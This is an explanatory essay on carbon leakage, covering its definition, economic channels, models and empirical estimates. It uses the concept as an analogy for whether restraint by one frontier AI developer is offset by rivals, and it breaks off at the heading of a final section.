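# Carbon leakage as an analogy for restraint by a single AI developer

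## What is carbon leakage, and why is it compared with AI restraint?

Carbon leakage is the increase in greenhouse gas emissions abroad that follows when a country, or a group of countries, adopts a policy to cut its own. For example, a carbon tax makes steel more expensive to produce, and some of the steelmaking moves to a country without the tax. *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* (Pirlot, 2024) points out that leakage can affect any kind of climate policy, though most discussion concerns carbon taxes and emissions trading. In politics, the term is mostly used to object that a country acting alone pays for its policy without helping the climate if the emissions move elsewhere. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems face an objection of the same form, and some of them make it themselves. They argue that if one company slows down, its rivals will build the same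 systems anyway, so it achieves little beyond giving up the lead.

The climate version has a long history in the United States. In 1997, during negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set binding emission limits for developed countries, the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which objected to the direction of the talks. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, reads the vote as a protest against binding commitments for developed countries without any for developing countries over the same period. In the resolution, the Senate called the exemption of developing countries "environmentally flawed" and warned of serious harm to the American economy, including "significant job loss". The resolution was not binding, as Jack Kemp acknowledged on the day of the debate in an article supporting it, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997).

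Rendall (2015), in *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference*, quotes two US senators on how leakage would work. Frank Murkowski expected production to shift to the industrialising countries, and thought that "even a modest increase" in their emissions per head would negate whatever anyone else did under Kyoto. Wendell Ford said that every ton saved in the developed world would be "made up – and then some – in the developing world". The objection returned before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, when the *Wall Street Journal* advised President Obama to "call the whole thing off". In 2011 George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, said that closing steel mills and aluminium smelters would not save the planet: "All we will be doing is exporting valuable jobs out of Britain."

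*Parallels in reactionary argumentation in US congressional debates* (Davidson, 2008) compares the arguments made in Congress against Kyoto with those Southern congressmen made against abolishing slavery, and finds that both rationalise a dependence. That may well be right about the speakers' motives, but the leakage argument could still be sound. Whether it is depends largely on what share of the emissions cut in one place reappears elsewhere.

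In AI, the clearest statement of this concern comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that a pause by a single laboratory could start at once but "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, and that "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

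### The leakage rate

All of these claims are about quantities, although hardly anyone who makes them gives a number. Economists do. Call a cut *unilateral mitigation* when one country or group makes it without matching cuts by others. The *leakage rate* L is then the rise in emissions elsewhere that the cut causes, divided by the size of the cut:

$$L = \frac{\text{rise in emissions abroad caused by the cut}}{\text{cut in emissions at home}}$$

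Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions in the rest of the world go up by 20 tonnes as a result. The leakage rate is 20%, and the world emits 80 tonnes less than it would have. In general the world keeps a share 1 − L of whatever the country cuts. The subtraction is legitimate because, as Pirlot notes, emissions have the same effect on the climate wherever they occur. (It's worth remembering this premise, since the AI case may not have one like it.)

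At a leakage rate of 0%, emissions abroad don't change, and global emissions fall by the full 100 tonnes. At 100%, emissions abroad rise by as much as the country cut, so the global total stays the same. Osborne's remark holds only if the rate is close to 100%.

For Ford's "and then some" to be true, leakage must exceed 100%, which means that the cut raises world emissions. This can happen if industry moves to countries that use energy less efficiently, as the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2009. If a factory that emitted 100 tonnes closes, and its replacement abroad emits 130 tonnes to make the same goods, leakage is 130% and world emissions rise by 30 tonnes.

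The rate can also be negative. If the first country's cut lowers emissions abroad by 10 tonnes, perhaps because other countries adopt a clean technology that the first country paid to develop, then L is −10% and the world emits 110 tonnes less. Economists call this negative leakage.

Rendall calls the premise of complete leakage "dubious" and says that in many studies only a minority of the emissions leak. Partial leakage makes unilateral action more expensive, but not futile. To reduce world emissions by one tonne, a country has to cut 1/(1 − L) tonnes at home, where L is the leakage rate. That is 1.25 tonnes at a leakage rate of 20%, 2 tonnes at 50% and 10 tonnes at 90%. If the rate is high enough, a reasonable government might decide that its money would do more good elsewhere. But the speeches quoted above argue only that unilateral action is pointless, not that it costs more than it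 appears to.

Leakage includes only emissions "caused by the cut", which are hard to separate from other increases. Emissions in a developing country rise as its people get richer, so most of Murkowski's modest increase in emissions per head would have come whether or not the United States had cut anything. That rise makes the American cut a smaller part of the world total, which is discouraging, but it doesn't cancel any of the cut. Chinese exports raise the same difficulty. Rendall observes that much of the growth in China's emissions came from making goods for rich countries. But industries also moved there for cheap labour and other advantages that had nothing to do with climate policy. Finding the leakage rate requires comparing the actual world with one in which the country never made the cut, which nobody can observe.

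L also doesn't measure job losses. Pirlot describes how policymakers treat leakage as two risks, one to the climate benefit of a policy and one to the competitiveness of domestic firms. The Senate's resolution and Osborne's remarks don't separate the two, but one can be large while the other is small. If a coal-powered smelter closes in one country and a hydroelectric one with a tenth of the emissions opens in another, the first country loses all of the smelter's jobs, but its leakage rate is only 10%.

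### The same claim about AI

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. *Restraint* is a developer's decision to delay, limit or forgo training or releasing a more capable model. By analogy with carbon leakage, *capability leakage* is the part of one developer's restraint that its rivals offset by advancing faster or further in response.

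The words "in response" matter here for the same reason that "caused by the cut" mattered above. Suppose developer A is on course to finish a system with a given capability in January, and developer B in July. A decides to wait a year. If B keeps to its schedule, A has lost its lead, but there has been no capability leakage, and the first such system arrives six months later than it would have. Now suppose instead that A's customers and some of its researchers move to B and help it finish in April. The delay is then three months instead of six, so half of it has leaked. B would have had to finish in January for A's restraint to cause no delay.

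Anthropic's sentence about the front-runner and the fear of ceding the frontier to China are both about who leads, so they fit the first and second of these stories equally well. Losing the lead is a real loss to a company or country, much as losing a smelter is, but it does not alone show that the restraint had no effect on when the technology arrives.

Safety is a serious reason to care who leads, apart from profit and national pride. Anthropic also warned that if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", everyone could end up less safe. The *Wall Street Journal* made a similar point about inefficient factories, that the replacement may be worse than what it replaces. We can add up emissions from clean and dirty factories in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no common unit for comparing similar AI systems built by careful and careless developers.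 One could measure capability leakage in months of delay, in the level of capability that rivals reach, or in risk, and a single act of restraint might score well on one measure and badly on another.

Some writers already describe AI in terms that could have come from the leakage debate. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion piece from the Australian Institute of International Affairs on whether the world can still pause AI, says of American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China that "capability migrated rather than disappeared". Its evidence is that within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, the sort of hardware the controls were meant to block. This shows that some replacement took place, but not whether China ended up with a tenth or nine tenths of the computing power it would otherwise have had, which matters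 most for judging the controls. The case also differs from a company holding back its own work, because it concerns one state withholding goods from another.

When people in AI talk about a leak, they often mean that somebody has stolen or published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. In capability leakage, a rival can speed up because a competitor has left the market, without copying any of that competitor's files. Amodei's proposals address theft separately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), so that a slowdown does not let China overtake. When a developer trains a less capable model, others have less to steal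 or copy, and this effect may work against capability leakage. Amodei (2026) also grants, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that holds back might slow its followers down, which would be the AI counterpart of negative leakage.

### Two ways of making no difference

The moral argument behind both objections is older than either debate. The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed it in a 1975 essay about people who agree that it would be better if nobody did a certain thing, but justify doing it themselves by saying that their own conduct won't matter. Glover found two different arguments in this reasoning.

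One argument, which philosophers call the insignificant-difference argument, is that my share is too small to matter. Someone might decide that the world's population problem is so vast that one more child won't affect it, or that a gift to charity would achieve almost nothing. The other, the no-difference argument, is that my conduct makes no difference at all, because someone else will do the thing if I don't. Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, knowing that another scientist would accept it if he refused. Glover also included the citizen who doesn't vote because one vote won't change the result, though Rendall sees no real distinction between the two cases, since the outcome would come about anyway in both.

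The two arguments need separate answers, and one of Glover's stories shows why. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits feel scruples, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that when many tiny contributions add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, not for none of it. That is a good reply to "my share is too small", though perhaps an incomplete one. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records a student's worry that one driver's fraction of the smog in Los Angeles is still very little to answer for.

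But this reply doesn't work against the excuse that someone else will do it. If a bandit stays at home and a substitute takes his beans, he hasn't spared the villagers even a fraction of their hunger. Glover admits that anyone who judges actions by their results will find this excuse hard to answer. It is also hard to accept, because it would cover a contract killer, whose job someone else will always take. The excuse is less of a problem for people who believe some acts are wrong whatever their results.

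Much of climate ethics deals with the first argument, debating whether one person's car journeys do any harm and whether they can be wrong if they don't. Carbon leakage belongs with the second argument. Rendall points out that nobody can plausibly call the emissions of the United States too small to matter, so people who defend those emissions say that other countries would emit the same amount instead. A frontier developer is in much the same position, because it is one of a few companies at the front of the field and the case against holding back alone rests on what the others would do.

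In Glover's example, if the scientist refuses the job, a replacement does all of it, so leakage is 100% by stipulation. Leakage of emissions is rarely total. If it is 20%, others emit a fifth of what was cut, so "someone else will" excuses at most a fifth of the emissions. With AI, someone else often does the same work a little later, so the strength of the excuse depends on how much the delay matters. Amodei, who rejects a halt, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent the time on safety work.

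### What the analogy would have to show

The similar structure of the two problems makes the comparison interesting, but it isn't enough to justify applying a conclusion from one field to the other. What else is needed depends on the conclusion.

Carbon leakage is a reason to expect rival AI developers to speed up when one developer holds back only if the same cause is at work in both cases. One cause of leakage is that fuel one country stops buying becomes cheaper for everyone else, so other countries burn more of it. If AI has no equivalent of the cheaper fuel, this kind of leakage gives no reason to expect rivals to speed up, even if the two cases sound alike.

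Even if emissions leakage and competitors' responses to AI restraint have the same cause, they may offset different shares of the original cut. A leakage rate of, say, 20% for a carbon tax depends on fuel prices, shipping costs and the policies of nearby countries. AI companies compete over chips, researchers and customers, so the carbon figure can't be used to estimate how much of one developer's restraint would be lost. This applies equally to arguments that restraint works and arguments that it fails.

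A moral argument about what a country owes also applies to a developer if it depends only on features that the two cases share. Some moral arguments about leakage don't depend on the leakage rate, so they could apply to AI even if the economics did not. Rendall, for example, grants for the sake of argument that every tonne leaks, but maintains that rich countries would still owe something for what they gain by emitting. An argument that relies on a tonne of emissions having the same effect wherever it comes from would be hard to apply to AI if it mattered which developer built the system.

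## How does a cut in one country raise emissions in another?

A cut in one country can raise emissions in another by driving industry to places with laxer rules, as Osborne and the American senators pictured, but it can also do so without any factory moving. Some side effects of a cut lower emissions abroad. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) sorts the effects into five channels: competitiveness, energy prices, technology, income, and leakage inside a regulated area. Governments may also change their own climate policies in response to a cut elsewhere, which is harder to model. The leakage rate is the net result of all of these effects.

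### Lost sales and relocated plants

Steelmakers that pay a carbon price lose orders to foreign competitors that don't. The competitors replace part of the lost production, at first from mills they already have. Investment shifts more slowly, as a company that keeps its existing mill running may still build the next one abroad. Chen and colleagues treat this as the long-run form of the same channel.

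Competitors usually replace only part of the output that regulated firms cut. When regulated mills produce less steel, its price rises and customers buy less of it. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Understanding overlapping policies*, show that this keeps replacement below 100% in a competitive market. Replacement comes closest to 100% when the regulated firms have only a small share of the market, customers keep buying at the higher price, and competitors have spare capacity. High transport costs protect the regulated firms from competitors, which is one reason leakage rates may differ between cement and steel.

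Even in an industry dominated by a few large firms, competitors can still replace much of the output that regulated firms cut. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, models such an industry and finds that competitors always replace more than half of that output if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

### Dirtier replacements

Leakage can pass 100% even when competitors replace only part of the lost output, provided that their plants are dirty enough. If regulated plants reduce their emissions only by producing less, then

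$$L = \frac{\text{emissions per unit abroad}}{\text{emissions per unit at home}} \times \text{share of lost output replaced}$$

If foreign plants replace 60% of the lost output and emit twice as much per unit, leakage is 2 × 60%, or 120%, and the policy raises world emissions.

This calculation assumes that the regulated plants don't get any cleaner, although a carbon price is meant to make them do so. Ritz's full formula allows for cleaner production, which makes a large difference. Suppose the regulated plants made 1,000 units and emitted one tonne for each. They now make 900 units and emit 0.9 tonnes for each, so their emissions fall from 1,000 tonnes to 810. Foreign plants replace 60 of the 100 lost units at two tonnes each, which adds 120 tonnes. The leakage rate is 120/190, or 63%. The foreign plants are as dirty as before and replace as much output, but global emissions now fall by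 70 tonnes. In Ritz's illustration, the European market for cold-rolled sheet steel, leakage is around 75% if the regulated mills can only cut output, and well below that if they can clean up enough.

*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) is the source of the model result usually cited for leakage above 100%. It found that energy-intensive industry might leave the rich countries of the OECD on a large scale, "with leakage rates as high as 130%". That figure is the top of a range, which depends on how firms compete. Ritz later gave the range as 50–130%, while the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, gave it as 25–130%.

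According to the IPCC, three assumptions mainly explain why Babiker's rates are so high. First, customers regard steel from different countries as identical, so a small difference in cost can move many orders. Second, larger plants produce more cheaply, so a country that gains some of the industry becomes more attractive to the rest. Third, firms act strategically instead of taking the market price as given. The IPCC also cites other studies that found such outcomes unlikely in real-world conditions. The 130% rate is therefore a possible result in a particular kind of market, not a forecast for climate policy in general.

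### Cheaper fuel

Cheaper fuel can cause leakage even when factories don't compete at all. If people in a country with no heavy industry drove less, the world price of oil would fall and people elsewhere would burn more.

A little algebra shows how large the effect is. Suppose the world burns fuel containing E tonnes of carbon, and countries without a climate policy burn a share s of it. When the price of fuel falls by 1%, those countries burn d% more and producers everywhere supply e% less, where d and e are the elasticities of demand and supply.

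Now the country with the policy cuts its use by a small amount, C tonnes, and the price falls by a fraction p. The other countries burn more:

$$\text{rise abroad} = d \cdot p \cdot sE$$

Producers supply less:

$$\text{fall in world supply} = e \cdot p \cdot E$$

Everything that producers supply gets burned, so the fall in supply must equal the original cut minus the rise abroad:

$$e \cdot p \cdot E = C - d \cdot p \cdot sE$$

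Solving this for p gives p = C / [E(e + s·d)]. Putting that back into the rise abroad and dividing by C gives the leakage rate:

$$L = \frac{s \cdot d}{e + s \cdot d}$$

*Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula in different notation. In its model, d combines two reactions to cheap fuel. Firms use more of it in place of other inputs, and customers buy more of the goods that take a lot of fuel to make.

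With s = 0.8, d = 0.5 and e = 1, the formula gives 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. Suppose the world burns 1,000 tonnes, 800 of them in the other countries, and the country with the policy cuts 10 tonnes. The price falls by about 0.7%, the other countries burn 2.9 tonnes more, and producers leave 7.1 tonnes in the ground.

The supply elasticity e matters most at the extremes. If producers would pump the same amount at any price, e is zero and leakage is 100%, however weakly other countries respond, because the price keeps falling until somebody burns what is left. If producers stop as soon as the price dips, e is very large and leakage is close to zero. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) suggests that coal used in power plants is closer to the second case, since coal isn't scarce and its price depends mainly on the cost of digging it up.

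Leakage also occurs when a small country cuts its fuel use. The cut lowers the world price only slightly, but buyers in other countries, who use nearly all the world's fuel, then pay that lower price. With s close to 1 and the same elasticities, leakage is 33%, higher than for the larger country. If countries with half of the world's fuel use acted together, it would be 20%.

The formula assumes one world market, a small cut, and no limits on emissions in the other countries. A country with a binding cap can't raise its emissions when oil gets cheaper. The formula also leaves out time. Fullerton and colleagues mention an early model by Felder and Rutherford in which the oil that a carbon tax leaves unused delays the other region's switch to synthetic fuels, which emit even more carbon. After several decades in that model, further cuts have negative leakage, meaning that they lower the other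 region's emissions too.

The fuel channel may matter more than the factory channel, though politicians talk far more about factories than about fuel prices. *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2007) compares two small models with the results of the large economic models that researchers use to predict leakage. One small model is built around competition between energy-intensive firms, and the other around the world energy market. The energy-market model captured the main mechanisms better.

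### Income and clean technology

Both channels above also change incomes. Cheap oil saves importers money and reduces exporters' earnings, and a country that wins steel orders has higher incomes. People with more money buy more of most things, including things that produce emissions, which tends to raise emissions in the countries that gain and lower them in those that lose. But richer people may also want a cleaner environment. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) includes this effect in its model of the Kyoto Protocol, where governments set climate policy partly according to national income. As Fullerton and colleagues describe the result, a region that gains income from another region's cut may raise its own pollution tax, and leakage can then be negative. This depends on governments responding to their citizens' wishes about the climate, so it can't be counted on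 everywhere.

Technology is a stronger reason to expect some negative leakage. A carbon price makes it profitable to invent things that save energy or avoid fossil fuels. Firms abroad may then use a better wind turbine or furnace because it's cheaper to run, even if their own government does nothing. In Gerlagh and Kuik's large model, leakage became negative with only "moderate levels of international technology spillover".

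This works only if the policy produces inventions that nobody would otherwise have made so soon, and those inventions reach other countries. Patents and export restrictions can slow their spread. A policy that reduces emissions by closing factories may not produce any inventions, even if it cuts as many tonnes as one that makes factories redesign their furnaces.

Other countries can also copy the policy itself. Schwerhoff and colleagues quote the political economist Elinor Ostrom's example of Los Angeles, which took decades to control its air pollution, while Beijing and other cities moved quickly once they had seen the benefits. A pioneer also shows what a policy costs, and cautious governments may do more once they know. Schwerhoff and colleagues count six ways in which one country's cuts may lead to cuts elsewhere and three in which they raise emissions, and think the six could well outweigh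 the three. But the count proves little, since they admit most of the effects are difficult to quantify, and their model adds the effects up as if none influenced the others.

### Capital that the other sector loses

Fullerton and colleagues found another source of negative leakage, which they call the abatement resource effect. It needs no new technology and no change in anybody else's policy. In an economy with two sectors, a higher carbon tax on one leads its firms to reduce their emissions by using more of something else, for example by building wind turbines so that they can burn less coal. The turbines take capital and labour. If these are limited, the other sector has less to use, so it shrinks and emits less too. The two sectors can also stand for two countries, as long as capital moves freely between them.

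The familiar effect is still there and works in the opposite direction. The tax makes the taxed sector's product more expensive, so consumers switch to the other product and the other sector grows. The net change in the other sector's emissions is

$$\text{change in emissions} = a \cdot c \cdot t \cdot (\sigma_U - \sigma_Y)$$

where a is the taxed sector's share of the capital, c is carbon's share of its costs and t is the percentage rise in the tax. The two sigmas are elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily people swap one thing for another when relative prices change. σ_U describes consumers choosing between the two products, and σ_Y describes the taxed firms choosing between carbon and capital. Leakage is negative when σ_Y is greater than σ_U, that is, when the firms can give up carbon more easily than their customers can give up the product.

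The result requires that consumers not regard the two products as perfect substitutes, that the taxed firms can replace some carbon with capital or labour, and that capital and labour can move between the sectors. Electricity is a good candidate because households have few alternatives to it and utilities can generate it in several ways. For steel from two countries, leakage is positive because customers hardly care which they buy, which makes σ_U large.

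In one of the paper's examples, each sector has half of the capital, carbon makes up half of the taxed sector's costs, and the tax rises by 10%. With σ_U = 0.5 and σ_Y = 2, emissions in the other sector fall by nearly 4%. If both sectors started with equal emissions, the leakage rate is about −23%. But very few industries spend half their budget on carbon. If carbon is a tenth of costs instead, the same equations give a leakage rate of only about −4%.

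So the effect is real but may often be small, and the model leaves out the fuel-price channel. Elliott and Fullerton later tested the idea in a much larger model with many countries and goods. They confirmed that whether the negative effect outweighs the positive ones depends on how easily consumers can switch products compared with how easily firms can switch inputs. (It's also a slightly odd kind of good news, since the other sector pollutes less only because it produces less.)

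### The waterbed effect

Leakage can also happen between countries that share a climate policy. In an emissions trading system, such as the European Union's, the authorities cap emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, each for one tonne, which firms buy and sell. If one member country closes its coal plants, their owners no longer need permits, so the price falls until other firms buy the unused permits and emit those tonnes instead. When the cap is fixed and binding, the offset is exactly 100%, whatever the elasticities are.

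A cap on total emissions is the one case where "someone else will do it" is true by design, because others can use the permits that one emitter gives up. A government that closes coal plants can prevent this waterbed effect by buying and destroying the permits the plants would have used. A carbon tax has no waterbed effect because it doesn't fix total emissions.

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, separate the waterbed effect from what they call internal leakage, which is the displacement of emissions within the system before the permit price has changed. If L is the rate of internal leakage and W the waterbed effect, the share of a country's cut that survives is

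$$(1 - L)(1 - W)$$

If the Netherlands put an extra carbon price on its power stations, it might cut their emissions by 100 tonnes but import electricity from German coal plants that emit 40 tonnes to produce it. Demand for permits across the system would then fall by 60 tonnes. Under a fixed cap, others would use all 60 tonnes of permits, and total emissions would not fall. If the system cancelled half of the unused permits, total emissions would fall by 30 tonnes. Under a carbon tax, they would fall by the full 60.

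A partial waterbed can also make a bad policy worse. If a country cuts 100 tonnes at home but imports power so dirty that internal leakage is 150%, demand for permits rises by 50 tonnes. Total emissions would not rise under a fixed cap, but they rise by 25 tonnes if the cap adjusts by half of any change in demand. Unlike a carbon price on power stations, support for wind and solar power reduces the need for fossil power both at home and in the countries that export electricity, so its internal leakage is negative.

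The European system stopped having a simple fixed cap when the EU agreed a reform in 2018. Under its rules, a reserve takes in permits when too many are in circulation, and from 2023 it cancels those it holds above a limit. In the 2019 paper on overlapping policies, Perino and colleagues calculated what this meant for a country acting alone, assuming that the surplus would last until 2030. The waterbed would undo about 21% of a net fall in permit demand in 2020, 53% of one in 2025 and all of one in 2030. Under these rules the same coal plant could be worth closing in one year and, as far as emissions are concerned, not worth closing ten years later. (They leave out politics. A low permit price may persuade governments to set a tighter cap next time, and then part of the cut would survive after all.)

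### Governments that respond to a cut

The responses described so far come mostly from firms and consumers reacting to prices. A government might also decide that another country's cut allows it to do less itself. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) is the classic analysis of this response, and its results depend on whether the countries negotiate.

Without negotiations, each government weighs the cost of its own cuts against the benefit of a better climate for its own people. If one country cuts more than this calculation justifies, because it also cares about something else, less damage remains. Cutting another tonne is then worth less to the other countries, so they cut a little less. In the version of this model that Schwerhoff and colleagues use, the other countries offset a share b/(b + c) of the extra cut, where b measures how quickly the benefit of cutting another tonne declines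 and c how quickly the cost rises. If c is three times b, they offset 25% of the extra cut. They never offset all of it, so total emissions still fall. If the benefit of cutting another tonne doesn't decline, b is zero and the other countries have no reason to cut less.

Negotiations can produce a worse result. Suppose that two countries are about to bargain over a joint agreement, and one commits itself beforehand to large cuts whether or not the talks succeed. The other country now has less to fear from failure, because it will benefit from those cuts anyway, so it can hold out for an agreement that asks less of it. Hoel showed that total emissions may then end up higher than if the first country had bargained selfishly. This happens if the other country's cuts shrink by more than the first country's grow, which depends on the costs and benefits to each. The argument also assumes that the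 other government is purely self-interested and that the first country can't withdraw its promise. Konrad and Thum (2011), in *Unilateral Action and Negotiations about Climate Policy*, similarly conclude that when countries are unsure of each other's costs, a unilateral commitment makes an efficient agreement less likely because it leaves less to gain from one.

Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, objects that Hoel's model leaves out the good example a country might hope to set. In Hoel's model everyone already knows what cuts cost, so nobody can learn by watching. Brandt supposes instead that governments are uncertain about the costs, that the costs are similar everywhere, and that one country has privately found out that they are low. Just announcing this would not work, because the others would suspect a trick to make them do more. But if the country makes deep cuts itself, it shows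 that it believes what it says, and the others may follow. The argument weakens if costs differ a lot between countries, or if the first country's own information is poor. Brandt also finds that the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from the others, so it is also the one most likely to have overestimated that response.

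## How much leakage has been predicted, and how much observed?

*Ex-ante* studies use models to forecast how much leakage a policy will cause, and *ex-post* studies measure how much occurred after the policy took effect. Most models predict that a moderate share of an emissions cut will leak. Ex-post studies usually find less leakage, and often none distinguishable from chance.

Chen and colleagues reviewed both kinds of study for emissions trading systems around the world. They searched two academic databases in May 2024 and found 79 relevant studies, 41 ex-ante and 38 ex-post. They dropped 15 ex-post studies with a medium or high risk of bias, for example from a badly chosen comparison group, which left 64. They kept all the ex-ante studies because no standard test exists for the quality of a modelling study.

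### What the models predict

Twenty-five of the ex-ante studies give leakage rates that can be compared, ranging from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. Chen and colleagues call the mean illustrative and warn against applying it to any particular trading system, which seems wise because the estimates vary so widely.

To find out why the predictions differ, Chen and colleagues ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis that used 217 estimates from earlier studies as its data points. If a policy covers a further 10% of world emissions, the predicted leakage rate is nearly five percentage points lower, because there are fewer places for emissions to move to. In one of the models, by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's efforts. Measures meant to prevent leakage, such as a charge on imports, are associated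 with rates about nine percentage points lower.

The choice of model matters more than those measures. A general-equilibrium model represents a whole economy, so a change in the price of steel also affects wages, incomes and every other market. Other models cover only one industry or one fuel. General-equilibrium models give leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower, perhaps because adjustments in the rest of the economy absorb part of the shock. Two earlier reviews found higher rates in general-equilibrium models, but Chen and colleagues think those reviews may have included single-industry or single-fuel models with unusually low estimates.

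In the meta-regression, a higher carbon price goes with slightly less leakage, though we might expect it to cause more. Chen and colleagues describe this effect as close to zero, but it is an effect per dollar. Taken literally, a price $50 higher would go with a leakage rate about ten points lower. This is weak evidence that high prices prevent leakage, because in most general-equilibrium studies the researcher chooses an emissions target and the model calculates the price needed to reach it. Anything that affects both the price and the leakage rate, such as the number of countries taking part, can then create a link between them. Among models that are not general-equilibrium, the link is not statistically significant.

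### What happened to trade, electricity and investment

Chen and colleagues sorted the ex-post studies into four groups by where the researchers looked for leakage, and calculated an average effect for each group.

| Where researchers looked | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | 3 |
| Electricity generated outside the regulated area | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 | 4 |
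| Emissions transferred within firms | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 4 |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 | 4 |

When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect at all. Only the effect on investment is clearly positive overall.

These numbers measure changes in different things, such as imports or the number of foreign subsidiaries, so none of them is a leakage rate. The 1.07 for investment, for example, doesn't mean that 107% of the emissions leaked. To turn one of these numbers into a leakage rate, we would also need to know how much pollution abroad the change caused and how far emissions fell at home. Suppose a carbon price raises the emissions from making a country's imports by 3%, from 100 million tonnes to 103 million. The leakage rate is 10% if the country's own emissions fell by 30 million tonnes, but 75% if they fell by only 4 million.

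The investment studies are especially hard to convert because some count only subsidiaries, and a new subsidiary could be a steel mill or a sales office. Still, the studies found that Italian and German firms covered by the EU's trading system invested more outside it, particularly in industries that trade a lot or can move easily. Firms covered by China's regional pilot systems also moved investment, both to other parts of China and abroad, within about four years and at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, also cited by Chen and colleagues, found that polluting industries shifted investment in response to the EU system, but that overall leakage was small.

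Leakage should be easy to find in multinational companies, since those with plants on both sides of a border can move production without building anything. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) studied companies with operations inside and outside the EU and found no significant evidence of such transfers. In China, regulated firms did transfer emissions to unregulated firms with the same owner. Companies covered by the trading systems in Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well, which is negative leakage. So the average effect of almost zero combines positive and negative leakage. The results for Europe and China may differ because moving production to another province is easier than moving it to another country.

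Electricity also crosses state borders easily in the United States. California and a group of northeastern states each run a carbon trading system that covers power stations. When a carbon price makes local electricity more expensive, utilities can buy power from the next state over existing lines. In the northeast, they bought it mainly from nearby gas-fired plants. Chen and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.39 on electricity from sources other than coal, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.83, and a smaller but better established effect of 0.05 on coal power, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.09.

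A gas plant emits perhaps 40% as much as the coal plant it replaces, so leakage stays partial even if gas replaces all of the lost power. Caron and colleagues estimated leakage of 45% for the Californian system, and Daubanes and colleagues estimated 42% for a switch from coal to gas. Daubanes and colleagues added that the United States had exported more coal as its own power stations switched to gas, and that world gas production had grown. Counting these could push leakage above 100%. Both estimates come from models, but Chen and colleagues found that models and measurements come closest to agreeing on electricity, so leakage of this size should be taken seriously for a small region with a well-connected grid.

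### Leakage rates from trade data

Some economists have estimated the leakage rate itself from records of trade and emissions. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing policies?*, used satellite data to track emissions from individual cement and steel plants in 140 countries. These two industries produce over 40% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. For each $1 increase in the carbon price per tonne of carbon dioxide, the plants reduced their emissions by 1.3%. Trade offset about 13% of those reductions.

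On these figures, a carbon price of $10 reduces a plant's emissions by about 13%, and the leakage is less than 2% of the plant's original emissions. The leakage came from larger imports, and Teusch and colleagues found no evidence that countries bought more from places with dirtier plants. The full paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, describes the 13% as the result of "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

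*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) covered more of the economy, with 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. It estimated a leakage rate for each sector in each country, such as Belgian chemicals or Korean steel. The median rate was about 3% and the mean was 14%.

The two averages differ because a few of the rates are very high. Suppose that ten combinations have leakage rates of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 9, 25 and 90%. The median is 3%, but the mean is 14%, mostly because of the 90% rate. So leakage would probably be low in an industry picked at random, but a government would be unwise to assume that it would be low in steelmaking. Hemmerlé and colleagues found much higher rates in small open economies and in industries with high emissions, such as basic metals.

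Neither average is the share of all tonnes that leaked, which depends on the size of each cut. If the combination with 90% leakage is a small industry that cut its emissions by one tonne, while the other nine cut theirs by 100 tonnes each, total leakage is under 6%. It is over 80% if that industry cut 100 tonnes and the others cut one tonne each.

Hemmerlé and colleagues also differ from Teusch and colleagues about what countries import. They found that carbon taxes and trading systems led countries to import more goods and dirtier ones. Support for clean technology, and rules that don't work through prices, tended to make imports cleaner. The two papers cover different industries and periods, so both results may be right. If imports get dirtier, leakage will be higher than an estimate based only on the volume of trade.

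### Evidence of larger leakage

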